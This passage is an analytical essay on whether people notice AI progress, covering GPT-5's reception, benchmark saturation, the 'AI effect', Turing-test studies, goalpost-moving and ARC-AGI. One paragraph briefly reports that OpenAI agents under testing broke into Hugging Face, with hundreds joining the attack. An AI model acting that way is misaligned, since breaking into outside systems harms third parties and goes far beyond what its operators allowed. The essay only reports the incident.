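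Disappointment also depends on what people expected. A new whole number in a model's name suggested a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and some forecasters had thought that progress might speed up again in 2025. A forecaster who expected an acceleration and got a model that was merely on trend can reasonably push her forecast back without having forgotten GPT-4, because she has learnt that one of the faster scenarios did not happen.

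The figures available in August 2025 supported her. On METR's original estimates, GPT-5's horizon was only about 1.5 times o3's after almost four months, which implies a doubling time of roughly 200 days, against 165 for the trend since 2023. The new estimates of January 2026 cut the doubling time between o3 and GPT-5 to about 137 days, close to the new trend of 131. GPT-5's ECI score is also almost exactly on the line that Epoch AI later drew, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-5 is one of the models used to draw it.

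A weakness of Epoch AI's comparison is that its choice of benchmarks made a large gain likely for both generations. For each generation, Epoch AI picked benchmarks that were widely cited at the time and on which the older model had struggled, which left plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI calls its approach naive and the exercise subjective.

These points justify disappointment with GPT-5 as a product and the conclusion that it brought no new acceleration, but not the conclusion that AI progress had stalled. Observers who inferred a stall from the small step since o3 overlooked how little time had passed between the two releases.

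It is harder to say whether the episode shows normalization. If people had normalized AI progress, we would expect them to have underestimated how much better GPT-5 was than GPT-4. Posts about feeling let down do not show whether they did, because the people posting may have judged the difference accurately and still expected more.

### Frequent releases and lost points of comparison

Most people compare a new model with the one it replaces, so the time between releases largely determines m. Epoch AI has measured how long each model stayed at the top of the ECI. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, at 98 days, and GPT-5 led for 61.

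At 15 points a year, a seven-week step adds about two points. If the companies had made the same progress but released a record-setting model only once a year, each step would have added 15. Progress would probably feel faster on the yearly schedule, although the rate would be the same.

Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. Counting only clear differences would moderately lengthen several leads. The count also uses current scores, not the ones people saw at the time. Neither point undermines the argument about perception, since a new leader that is statistically hard to tell from the old one is the sort of step users would dismiss.

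Frequent releases can make AI progress seem slower to someone who tries each model, but they can also make it look faster in a dataset with one entry per release. Epoch AI guarded against this second effect in its April 2026 study by preparing the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between releases with a straight line. Its broad conclusions stayed the same.

A test that suited older models may be too easy to measure how much newer ones have improved. Epoch AI could not easily compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 directly, because newer models had saturated most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 scored meaningfully. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, o3 scored 93%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the smaller model o4-mini scored 99%.

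Sometimes a benchmark turns out to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it was no longer a useful measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the set, and found that at least 59% of them, or about one in six problems in the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

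OpenAI had good reason to drop SWE-bench Verified, but observers lost a familiar reference point. A programmer may remember roughly what the best models scored on it in 2024. She can no longer compare that number with a trustworthy 2026 score, and she now has reason to doubt the old number too. Anyone who switches to a newer, harder benchmark starts again with low scores and a short history.

Companies also withdraw the models themselves. In January 2026, METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models in its original dataset, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Re-testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would also have required significant changes to the software that lets models use tools. People who want to check their memory of AI in 2020 therefore have to rely mostly on records.

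The ECI partly solves this problem. Epoch AI recalculates past scores when it adds models and tests, but GPT-4 scores 125.8 in one edition and 126.2 in a later one, a trivial difference compared with the 36 points gained since GPT-4. A shared index like this is a much steadier baseline than any single benchmark, but it takes more effort to use, because observers have to look up a number instead of remembering what it was like to use the model.

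### Signs that people noticed in 2026

Several heads of AI companies have expressed concern about AI's pace, although they should be among the worst affected if following AI every day dulled people's sense of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him about the need to pace the frontier, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An open letter with almost the same title as Amodei's essay, "Pacing the Frontier", had appeared in July.

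This is good evidence against the strongest form of the boiling-frog claim, that nobody living through an acceleration in AI can notice it. It is weaker evidence about people other than Amodei, because he can see models that the public cannot, and his company measures how much of its own research AI does. He therefore relies much less on memory than a programmer who tries each public release. He also has a commercial interest in how powerful AI seems to people, though this does not explain why he would ask for a slower pace.

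The incidents of 2026 drew attention well beyond the AI companies. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, Axios reports in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The New York City Council heard from current and former employees of the AI companies in early October, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

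Officials were still responding almost three months after the attack, which fits Moore and colleagues' expectation that people find dramatic events harder to get used to than slow trends. But the attack, like any startling feat, is evidence about how capable AI is, and a person could be alarmed by it without having a view on whether progress is accelerating.

News about the pace of AI progress may get less attention than other AI news. METR's January 2026 update shortened the time horizon's estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so the horizon had been growing faster than people thought. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a LessWrong post, says that other AI news had overshadowed the release and that the writer had only just found out about it. One person's impression is weak evidence, but even people who read about AI every day could plausibly miss an acceleration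 because they never see the figure that measures it.

The case that people normalize AI progress still rests on examples like these and the reception of GPT-5, not on measurement. Researchers could use Moore and colleagues' method and count news reports or posts about each incident, to see whether later incidents drew less attention than earlier ones of similar severity. Severity would be hard to hold constant, because the incidents of 2026 were few and very different. A fall in coverage would also be as hard to interpret as the fall in weather tweets.

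A survey could extend the test suggested for the translator by asking the same people every few months how much AI had improved over the past three months and over the past two years. If their baselines were drifting, their two-year estimates would fall further and further below the measured improvement, while their three-month estimates stayed accurate.

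## The AI effect: discounting what machines have achieved

An observer can keep perfect records of AI and still see little progress if she stops counting each ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Suppose that in 2015 she lists twenty tasks that she thinks require intelligence. Each time a machine manages one, she decides it can't have required intelligence after all and crosses it out. Whenever she checks, machines can do none of the tasks left on the list. That stays true even if they go from mastering two tasks a year to six, so she could see the acceleration only in the items she has crossed out.

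In the strict sense, a person shows the AI effect if they counted an ability as a sign of intelligence and stopped doing so because a machine achieved it. To establish this, we need to know what they thought before and after, and that the machine's success changed their mind. People who complain of the AI effect usually have good evidence only of what the person thought afterwards. Someone who shrugs at a chess computer, for example, may never have thought that chess was a good test of intelligence.

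A group can also seem to change its mind when none of its members has. This would happen if most of the commentary before a machine wins at chess came from people who think chess is a test of intelligence, and most of it afterwards came from people who never thought it was one.

### The wording of Tesler's saying

The computer scientist Larry Tesler came up with the best-known statement of the idea in about 1970. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), and people commonly quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler corrected this in *CV*, a web page listing his adages, where he wrote that he had said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

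The popular wording is about the name of a research field, while Tesler's own is about intelligence. People in an office can stop calling their document scanner AI and still believe that reading takes intelligence. Tesler's explanation was that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine can do must be something else. He thought they treat the abilities of animals the same way.

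The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that other fields soon absorbed AI's practical successes, which left AI researchers with only the problems they had not yet solved. She called this an "odd paradox". The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they tend to regard it as just computation.

The term "AI effect" has come to cover at least three changes. People may redefine intelligence to exclude what machines can do, stop calling a working technology AI, or start to value other human traits more. Only the first fits the strict definition, and evidence for one change does not establish the others.

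### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and critics said it had won by brute force, searching through enormous numbers of moves without understanding the game. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a standard case of the AI effect, arguing that chess had been a proxy for thinking but mattered less as soon as a machine had won.

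Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Northwestern University, had already made the brute-force objection six years before the match, in *Where's the AI?* (1991). He noted that toy shops sold chess programs and that nobody claimed they were AI. In his account, researchers had taken up chess because they hoped to learn how to solve problems in general. Programs that won by high-speed search taught them nothing about that, so researchers usually did not count such programs as AI.

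Anyone who held this view in 1991 did not have to change it in 1997. Schank's article doesn't show that the whole field was consistent, though, because he also wrote that people had once regarded chess programs as AI. If opinion shifted, it did so while the programs were getting good, well before one beat the world champion.

Schank denied that the criterion for AI had shifted. He said AI researchers had always agreed that AI differed from other programming in whether a solution would "scale up" from a few examples to the general problem. But he knew of no place where anyone had written this down in the 1960s or 1970s, because it had seemed too obvious to state. He first put it on paper after chess programs had become good, so readers have only his memory as evidence that the criterion came before those programs.

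Hofstadter is a clearer case of a changed view, because he put his earlier one in print. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, not only a chess player. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game in a match against Kasparov, he openly acknowledged changing his mind, telling *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. His case meets all three conditions of the strict definition, though whether he was right to change his view is a separate question.

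### Optical character recognition and the loss of a name

Schank wrote that people had once regarded optical character recognition, the software that turns a picture of a page into text, as AI. By 1991 most people no longer did, and he thought this was because the software worked.

Schank gave three reasons why people discount what machines have achieved. People get used to the idea that a computer can do something new. They also confuse getting a machine to do something intelligent with modelling human intelligence, and a character reader clearly doesn't model a mind. Finally, most of the work of turning a prototype into a reliable product is ordinary software engineering, which doesn't feel like AI even to the people doing it. Schank saw this at his own company, which spent about thirty person-years building a program to read international bank-transfer messages. Programmers who had joined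 to work on AI spent their days on details such as the abbreviations of bank names, and asked where the AI was.

All of this could happen without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. A person can believe that a child needs intelligence to learn to read and still regard a scanner that reads text as office equipment. Schank also based his claim about what most people thought on his own impression, not a survey.

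Critics disappointed with AI as a field were also sometimes judging it by early promises that it had not yet met, rather than by a criterion they had moved. Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, noted that people had called AI and its sister field, artificial life, failures despite their practical uses. He traced this to grandiose early promises. Neither field had made anything that people could mistake for a living organism for more than an instant.

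### GPT-4.5 and the Turing test

By 2025 people were mistaking a machine for a human for minutes at a time, at least in text. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed a test in which an interrogator converses in writing with a person and a machine, both claiming to be human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which.

Jones and Bergen ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then had to say which was the human. Some models received only brief instructions and background information. Others also received a persona prompt telling them to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture and used slang. The table gives the percentage of the 1,023 games in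 which the interrogator took the AI system for the human.

| System | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators guessing at random would have chosen the machine as the human half the time. In both groups, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over the real person significantly more often than that. The study also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak machine, which they mostly did.

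Scientific American says that this result barely made the news and attributes this to moving goalposts, but it gives no count of news coverage. Even if coverage was thin, many critics had rejected the test long before a machine passed it. Jones and Bergen cite philosophers and computer scientists who argued in 1964 and 1995 that human judges are too easily fooled. In the early 1980s, the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block disputed what passing would mean, and by 2009 a survey of the debate had counted more than 800 claims and counter-arguments. Critics who had always thought the test measured how easily judges are fooled had no reason to be impressed in 2025.

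The result was also less surprising than it would have been a few years earlier. Jones and Bergen had already found that people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time in an easier version of the test, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. Someone who had read about that in 2024 would have seen GPT-4.5's success as one more step, much as users of o3 saw GPT-5.

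The AI effect could still play some part here. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that figure even without the persona prompt, since interrogators were right 64% of the time overall. Anyone who accepted Turing's figure in advance and then dismissed the result would have moved the goalposts. To show that many people did so, a researcher would need their earlier statements, which neither the experiment nor the article supplies.

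The interrogators' behaviour is better evidence that people have changed their view of what is distinctively human. Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the better reasons for deciding that it was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

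Jones and Bergen suggest that people may no longer see traditional kinds of intelligence as a sign of being human. People could take this view and still consider those abilities intelligence. An interrogator who believes that machines are excellent at arithmetic has a good reason not to ask about it, since a correct answer would not help her identify which witness is the person.

### Santoro and Monin's experiments

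The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether learning about AI changes what people regard as human. Their 2023 paper reports five studies with 5,111 participants in total. They named the result the "AI effect", although it is the third of the changes described above, not the one Tesler meant.

The study began with twenty human attributes, which Simmons (2023) lists in full in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*. Ten were "shared" with AI, including using logic, using language, doing computations, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten were "distinctive" of people, including having a personality, holding beliefs, being moral, having a sense of humour and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed this division. Respondents saw a small gap between human and AI ability on the shared attributes and a large gap on the distinctive ones.

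In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees did. The researchers had also predicted that the AI group would rate the shared attributes lower, but it did not. Santoro told Simmons that people did not say logic was less central to human nature, even if humans were no longer the best at it.

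The distinctive attributes also gained importance in three further experiments. One tested whether the effect came instead from thinking of a non-human thing in human terms, and another whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The last showed that mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

This is solid evidence that reading about AI leads people to put more weight on what they think it lacks, but it doesn't show that they discount what AI has achieved. Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, and a participant could rate love as more essential after reading about AI without changing her view of what takes intelligence.

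The ratings of the shared attributes, including logic and language, did not fall, but this is weak evidence against Tesler. His saying is about what people do once a machine has an ability, and the survey respondents thought that people were still better than AI at all twenty attributes, including doing computations. Some of the shared attributes, such as sensing temperature, were also never signs of intelligence.

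The experiments also predate the chatbots that most people now think of as AI. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin wrote that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and wondered whether regular users might no longer feel threatened by advances in AI. Chatbots now tell jokes and have recognisable personalities, so respondents to a new survey might move those attributes to the shared list. Later ratings of those attributes would then be informative, because people would have called them essential before a machine could imitate them.

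To test the strict AI effect properly, a researcher would ask the same people every year how much intelligence each of fifty tasks requires, including many that no machine can yet do. If the effect is real, ratings of a task should fall after a machine masters it, while ratings of the other tasks stay the same.

### Experiments since ChatGPT

Later experiments have not simply repeated Santoro and Monin's result. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people about two sides of the mind, agency (the ability to do things) and experience (the ability to feel), before and after they saw a language model's responses. According to the blogger pilyoung's summary, *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, 133 people took part and the material showed ChatGPT answering difficult questions.

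Afterwards the participants rated their own agency and experience more highly than before, but they considered both less uniquely human. The second result fits poorly with the idea that people respond to AI by guarding human uniqueness. It doesn't contradict Santoro and Monin, since an attribute can be essential to being human without being unique to humans. The study is small, and some of the change may come from participants answering the same questions twice.

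Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that humanlike machines can make people seem less human, an effect they call assimilation. When a machine seems to have something like a human mind, people see machines and humans as more alike. Because they still credit the machine with less of a mind than a person has, seeing the two as more alike raises their view of the machine and lowers their view of people.

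One of their five main experiments measured both movements. The 280 participants read an article about recent developments in AI, which ended for half of them by saying that AI could understand emotions and respond with empathy, and for the other half by saying that it could not really do so. Participants then rated AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (a mindless object) to 100 (a fully developed human). The group that read about empathic AI rated AI higher than the other group did (41 against 27) and the average person lower (78 against 83). After reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, this group was also more willing to choose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one (65% against 52%).

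In an experiment with 651 people, those who read about an AI therapist that responded to emotions saw other people as slightly less human than those who read about a simple survey program. Reading about an AI that made sophisticated medical diagnoses did not have this effect, so intelligence alone was not enough to cause it.

In another experiment, 451 participants watched a robot either dance, which makes it seem to have more of a mind, or run an obstacle course. Those who saw it dance rated people as less human than the others did when the robot was described as having ordinary abilities, but as more human when the description added infrared and X-ray vision. Kim and McGill argue that a robot with superhuman senses is too different to group with people, so it serves as a contrast.

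The differences in these ratings are small, about a third of a point or less on a seven-point scale. Kim and McGill also asked how human people seem, not which attributes are essential to being human. Still, the experiments show that people do not always respond to a humanlike machine by setting humanity further apart from it. Their response seems to depend on the kind of machine.

### Pride, lost mystery and relabelling

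Santoro and Monin favour an explanation close to Tesler's. They had noticed that when the program AlphaGo beat the best players of the board game Go, people often sounded defensive and quickly turned to what AI still could not do. They drew on social identity theory, in which people define their own group by contrast with others, and suggested that AI had become a new group for humans to contrast themselves with.

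Their results fit this explanation, but they also fit a more mundane one. Someone who has just read about AI may take "essential to being human" to mean "what people have and AI lacks", and answer accordingly without feeling threatened. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to vary how threatening the AI seems while keeping its abilities the same. Kim and McGill measured perceived threat in the robot experiment, and their result held after they controlled for it. This is evidence against threat as the cause of assimilation, but it doesn't show what caused the shift that Santoro and Monin found.

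Brooks's remark suggests that people withdraw credit when they learn how a machine works. If so, describing a language model in mechanical terms should make it seem less intelligent. Stone (2025) tested a similar idea on 529 people in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, varying whether a news story described the models in computational or human terms. The wording did not change how much of a mind participants attributed to the models. Participants were also willing to credit ChatGPT with thinking, and rated its capacity for it above that of infants and animals, though not above that of adults.

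The experiment is a weak test of the lost-mystery explanation, because readers learn little about how a model works from a metaphor in a news story. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* reports that people attributed more mental capacities to language models after watching a short video that presented them as companions. This suggests that presentation can raise people's estimate of a machine, whereas Brooks was describing how people explain its abilities away.

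Learning how a machine works can also lower someone's opinion of it by revealing its limits. Schank recalled a colleague at Yale in 1974 whose program recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten by comparing each sound with ten stored patterns. Schank decided that this was not AI because he did not think the method would work for every word in the language. To test the effect of lost mystery alone, an experiment would have to explain a method without revealing that it is narrow. Neither Stone's experiment nor the one on companions was set up to do that.

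Commercial relabelling is easier to distinguish from the other two explanations because use of the label "AI" should change with the financial incentive to use it. Schank described an early example from the boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Investors wanted to know where the AI was, so companies pointed to a component called the inference engine, a label he thought misleading. When funding for AI later became scarce, some researchers avoided the term "AI", but today companies use it freely in their marketing.

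Relabelling can explain why the name "AI" comes back when investors want it, which wounded pride and lost mystery cannot. But it explains only what people call a technology. It can account for why people stopped calling optical character recognition AI, but not for why Hofstadter changed his mind about chess.

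## When changing the criterion is justified

Hofstadter decided that chess did not require thought only after a computer had beaten Kasparov in a game. That looks like moving the goalposts, but he may simply have learnt something about chess. People who accuse AI's critics of moving the goalposts usually have an argument of this form in mind:

1. The critic accepted test T as a sign of ability P.
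2. A machine passed T.
3. The critic now denies that the machine has P.
4. Therefore the critic is evading the result.

A critic can accept a test in good faith, watch a machine pass it, and learn from the way it passed that the test was a poor one. Anyone who accuses her of moving the goalposts therefore has to show both that she changed her criterion and that she had no good reason to.

The premises can also fail, because "accepted as a sign" covers claims of very different strength. A critic who says that AI can't understand language because it can't write a coherent paragraph is treating the paragraph as necessary for understanding. If a machine writes one, her argument fails, but she isn't committed to saying that the machine understands. Hofstadter went further and treated success at chess as sufficient. Most critics never say whether they mean a necessary or a sufficient condition,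 and their accusers tend to assume they mean a sufficient one.

Some critics never accepted any test. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, thinks people deny AI's intelligence because they experience their own as self-awareness, and so expect self-awareness of anything intelligent. A person who has always required self-awareness has not moved any goalposts, but no test result could change her mind, so her verdict on a new model is no evidence of how fast AI is improving.

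It can also be unclear whether the machine passed. If a model saw the questions during training, as happened with parts of SWE-bench Verified, it has not taken the test the critic agreed to.

### The number in dispute

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the two sides disagree about when the premises do hold. Let p be the probability that the machine has the ability before anyone sees the result, h the chance that it passes if it has the ability, and f the chance that it passes if it doesn't. After a pass, the probability that it has the ability is

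p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of having an ability before it is tested, and systems with the ability pass the test 90% of the time. If systems without the ability pass only 1% of the time, a pass raises that 10% to 91%. If they pass half the time, a pass raises it only to 17%. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a pass is with the ability than without it, is 90 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

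The accuser holds the critic to an f of 1%, and the critic now says 50%. She may well have learnt that f is higher than she thought, because it depends on how many ways there are to pass without the ability, which is hard to know before anyone has built a machine that passes. She may also have picked 50% because it gives the answer she wanted, and the formula works equally well with either number.

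It does limit how she can respond, though. Suppose that before the test she gave an 80% chance that f was 1% and a 20% chance that it was 50%. After a pass, the probability that the test is weak, with f at 50%, should rise from 20% to 58%, and the probability that the machine has the ability should rise from 10% to 48%. So she is right to become more suspicious of the test, but she should also think it much more likely that the machine has the ability. To attribute the whole surprise to the test and leave her opinion of the machine unchanged, she needs further evidence, such as knowledge of how the machine passed.

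Weak tests also add up. Five passes with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 each would raise her estimate from 10% to 68% if the tests were independent. If the machine used the same shortcut on all five, the five passes count for little more than one. So a critic who has dismissed five tests in a row needs an explanation that covers all of them, and an accuser who lists five passes needs to show that the tests don't share a weakness.

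### Reasons to think that machines pass too easily

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, directly rejects the charge of goalpost-moving. He argues that we are right to infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess, because nobody is born knowing the game. A skilled player must have learnt it with a general ability that she could have used to learn many other things. A chess program may lack that ability, since its programmers supplied the skill. In the terms used above, f is low for people and high for machines, even though the test is the same.

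Chollet concluded that skill at a single task cannot demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Developers can increase a system's skill as much as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data, which hides how well the system would cope with something new.

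Hernández-Orallo (2016) had made a similar complaint in *AI Evaluation*. He noted that AI systems solve tasks "without featuring intelligence", partly because researchers design each one for its task, and that we often end up evaluating the researchers. He thought it fair to say that Deep Blue's team had defeated Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer. He recommended judging specialised systems by how well they perform their tasks and general ones by what they can learn.

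This argument is strongest against programs built to do one thing. A modern language model writes code, translates and solves logic puzzles with the same network, and nobody programmed each skill separately. Its developers may still have produced many of these skills by supplying training data, so the argument has some force, but a critic can no longer assume that passing a test reflects the programmers' cleverness.

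Sometimes people accept a test because of its name. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who called a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood something. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it did. Mitchell (2021) extends the complaint to benchmarks in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. When programs outscored people on tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", journalists reported in headlines that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only very limited versions of these abilities, and many let programs exploit statistical patterns in the questions.

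Anyone who took such a score as proof of understanding in 2019 was right to stop doing so after learning this. McDermott's trick also works on benchmarks. If a person would not accept a high score on "multiple-choice set 34" as evidence of understanding, she should not accept it when the same test has a grander name.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes some ways a program can get the right answer without having the ability being tested. A network trained to recognise skin cancer from photographs was highly accurate, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The article adds that exams designed for people rely on assumptions that nobody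 needed to state, such as that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet.

A machine can also make people notice a criterion they already had. The 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts* gives an example from a university seminar on friendship with chatbots. One student had close friends whom they knew only through text, which seems to imply that a chatbot could be a friend too. The student then realised that they had always assumed they and these friends would meet if one of them were travelling nearby, and would have been hurt if they hadn't. Nobody can assume that of a chatbot. The example is convincing because the student could check the criterion against how they already felt about people. It would be less convincing if the only evidence that the student already had the criterion were that it excluded machines.

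In *Brute force computation and intelligence*, Mihai Nadin (2023) proposes one fixed criterion for every task. He would call a machine intelligent only if it used no more energy and no more data than a living being doing the same thing. He also says that moving the goalposts does not help define AI, and in *Intelligence at any price?* he suggests that general machine intelligence may remain a moving target as long as the definition of AI is ambiguous.

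His criterion is measurable and he stated it in advance, but it is very different from what most people mean by intelligence. He uses it to rank plankton above the most sophisticated machinery. The data requirement is also harder to apply than it looks, because we would have to decide whether evolution counts as part of a person's training. And a machine that had failed for years could pass because engineers had built a more efficient chip, even if the machine's abilities hadn't changed.

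### The view that AI already meets the old standards

Most of these arguments show that a particular test was weak. Opponents reply that AI has now passed so many tests that these explanations are becoming less convincing. Scientific American describes a thought experiment by the writer's friend, in which someone takes today's AI back to 1995. The friend thinks most people then would call its intelligence humanlike, or even superhuman, and that only our standards have changed.

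He is probably right about what people in 1995 would say, but they would be judging a fluent machine by their experience of fluent people, who can also count the objects in front of them and remember yesterday's conversation. Nobody had tested their value of f on such a machine. Their verdict is therefore good evidence of what the old standard was, but weaker evidence that it was correct.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which Nature published in February, is the most prominent recent statement of the view. The four academics work at the University of California San Diego, in fields that include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argue from the behaviour of language models that AI has already reached human level, and they call the evidence clear in their subtitle. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, says that Nature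 invited the piece and that it followed a year of discussion between the four. She presents it as an answer to the question Turing asked in 1950.

The article is a comment and reports no new experiment, so its weight depends on whether behaviour is enough evidence of intelligence. In everyday life we have to judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, so demanding more of a machine seems like a double standard. Chollet would answer that the same behaviour supports different conclusions when we know it was produced in different ways. Language models learnt from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them more ways to sound intelligent than a person has. This is a good reason for a higher f, but it doesn't justify ignoring behaviour, and it gets weaker as models succeed at problems that nobody had written about.

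*Summits and Goalposts* calls the charge of goalpost-moving "half-correct". It compares AI's milestones to false summits, which look like the top of a mountain until a climber reaches them. For example, people thought that knowing common-sense facts was essential to understanding until language models saturated CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of such facts.

The essay uses a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to separate honest revisions from evasive ones. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if it responds to trouble with changes that lead to new predictions, as this one did. He called a programme degenerating if its changes only account for past observations, as when astronomers who put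 the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits. On this view, a critic of AI may change her criterion as often as she likes, as long as each change leads to new predictions about what machines will and won't be able to do.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

The essay's example of honest revision is the ARC-AGI series, which began with a benchmark in Chollet's 2019 paper. Each puzzle in that benchmark shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. Chollet tried to keep f low by making the evaluation puzzles different from the training ones and keeping some of them secret, so that developers could not program in the answers or get them through practice.

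The organisation ARC Prize now runs the series. The history in the table mostly follows *Summits and Goalposts*, and the latest results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Version | Released | Intended to measure | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2019 | Learning a new rule from a few examples | about 5% | about 80% in late 2024 |
| 2 | early 2025 | Interpreting symbols, combining and applying rules | – | near human level after about a year |
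| 3 | March 2026 | Exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning | under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the software |

In 2019 Chollet wrote that a system that solved the benchmark at human level could learn, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require humanlike "fluid" intelligence, the kind people use on unfamiliar problems. He called his claims highly speculative and compared them with the hope, in 1973, that progress in chess would carry over to thinking in general. He said they might prove entirely wrong, especially if the benchmark had unforeseen weaknesses that unintelligent shortcuts could exploit.

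This caveat entitled him to revise his view after OpenAI's o3 model scored about 80%. But almost any test might have unforeseen weaknesses, so a critic could use a caveat like this to dismiss any result. To justify relying on it, the critic has to find the shortcut, for instance by showing that the successful model fails on new puzzles of the same kind.

The third version is interactive. The player enters a simple game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

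ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra's result a major milestone and a noticeable jump in what leading models can do, but added "we are not claiming that it is AGI" because the benchmark's games are small and closed, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. ARC Prize also writes that it said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

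If that account of the launch is right, ARC Prize did not move the goalposts in September. It had treated passing its test as necessary for AGI but not sufficient, and it has also raised its opinion of the models, as Bayes' rule requires. But if every test in the series is only necessary, and a new one follows whenever AI passes the last, the organisation can keep saying "not yet" indefinitely. Its definition of AGI sets an end point in principle, but nobody can test every skill that people can learn.

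*Summits and Goalposts* argues that the series escapes this objection because each new version is like a prediction of where an unseen planet will be. The comparison is too generous. Galle could have looked through his telescope and found no planet, whereas a low first score is largely a result of the designers choosing problems that people can solve and current AI can't.

Before launching the third version, ARC Prize made one prediction that could fail. It expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. Astra proved this wrong, and ARC Prize reported the failure in the same post as the scores. That is better evidence of good faith than releasing another hard test.

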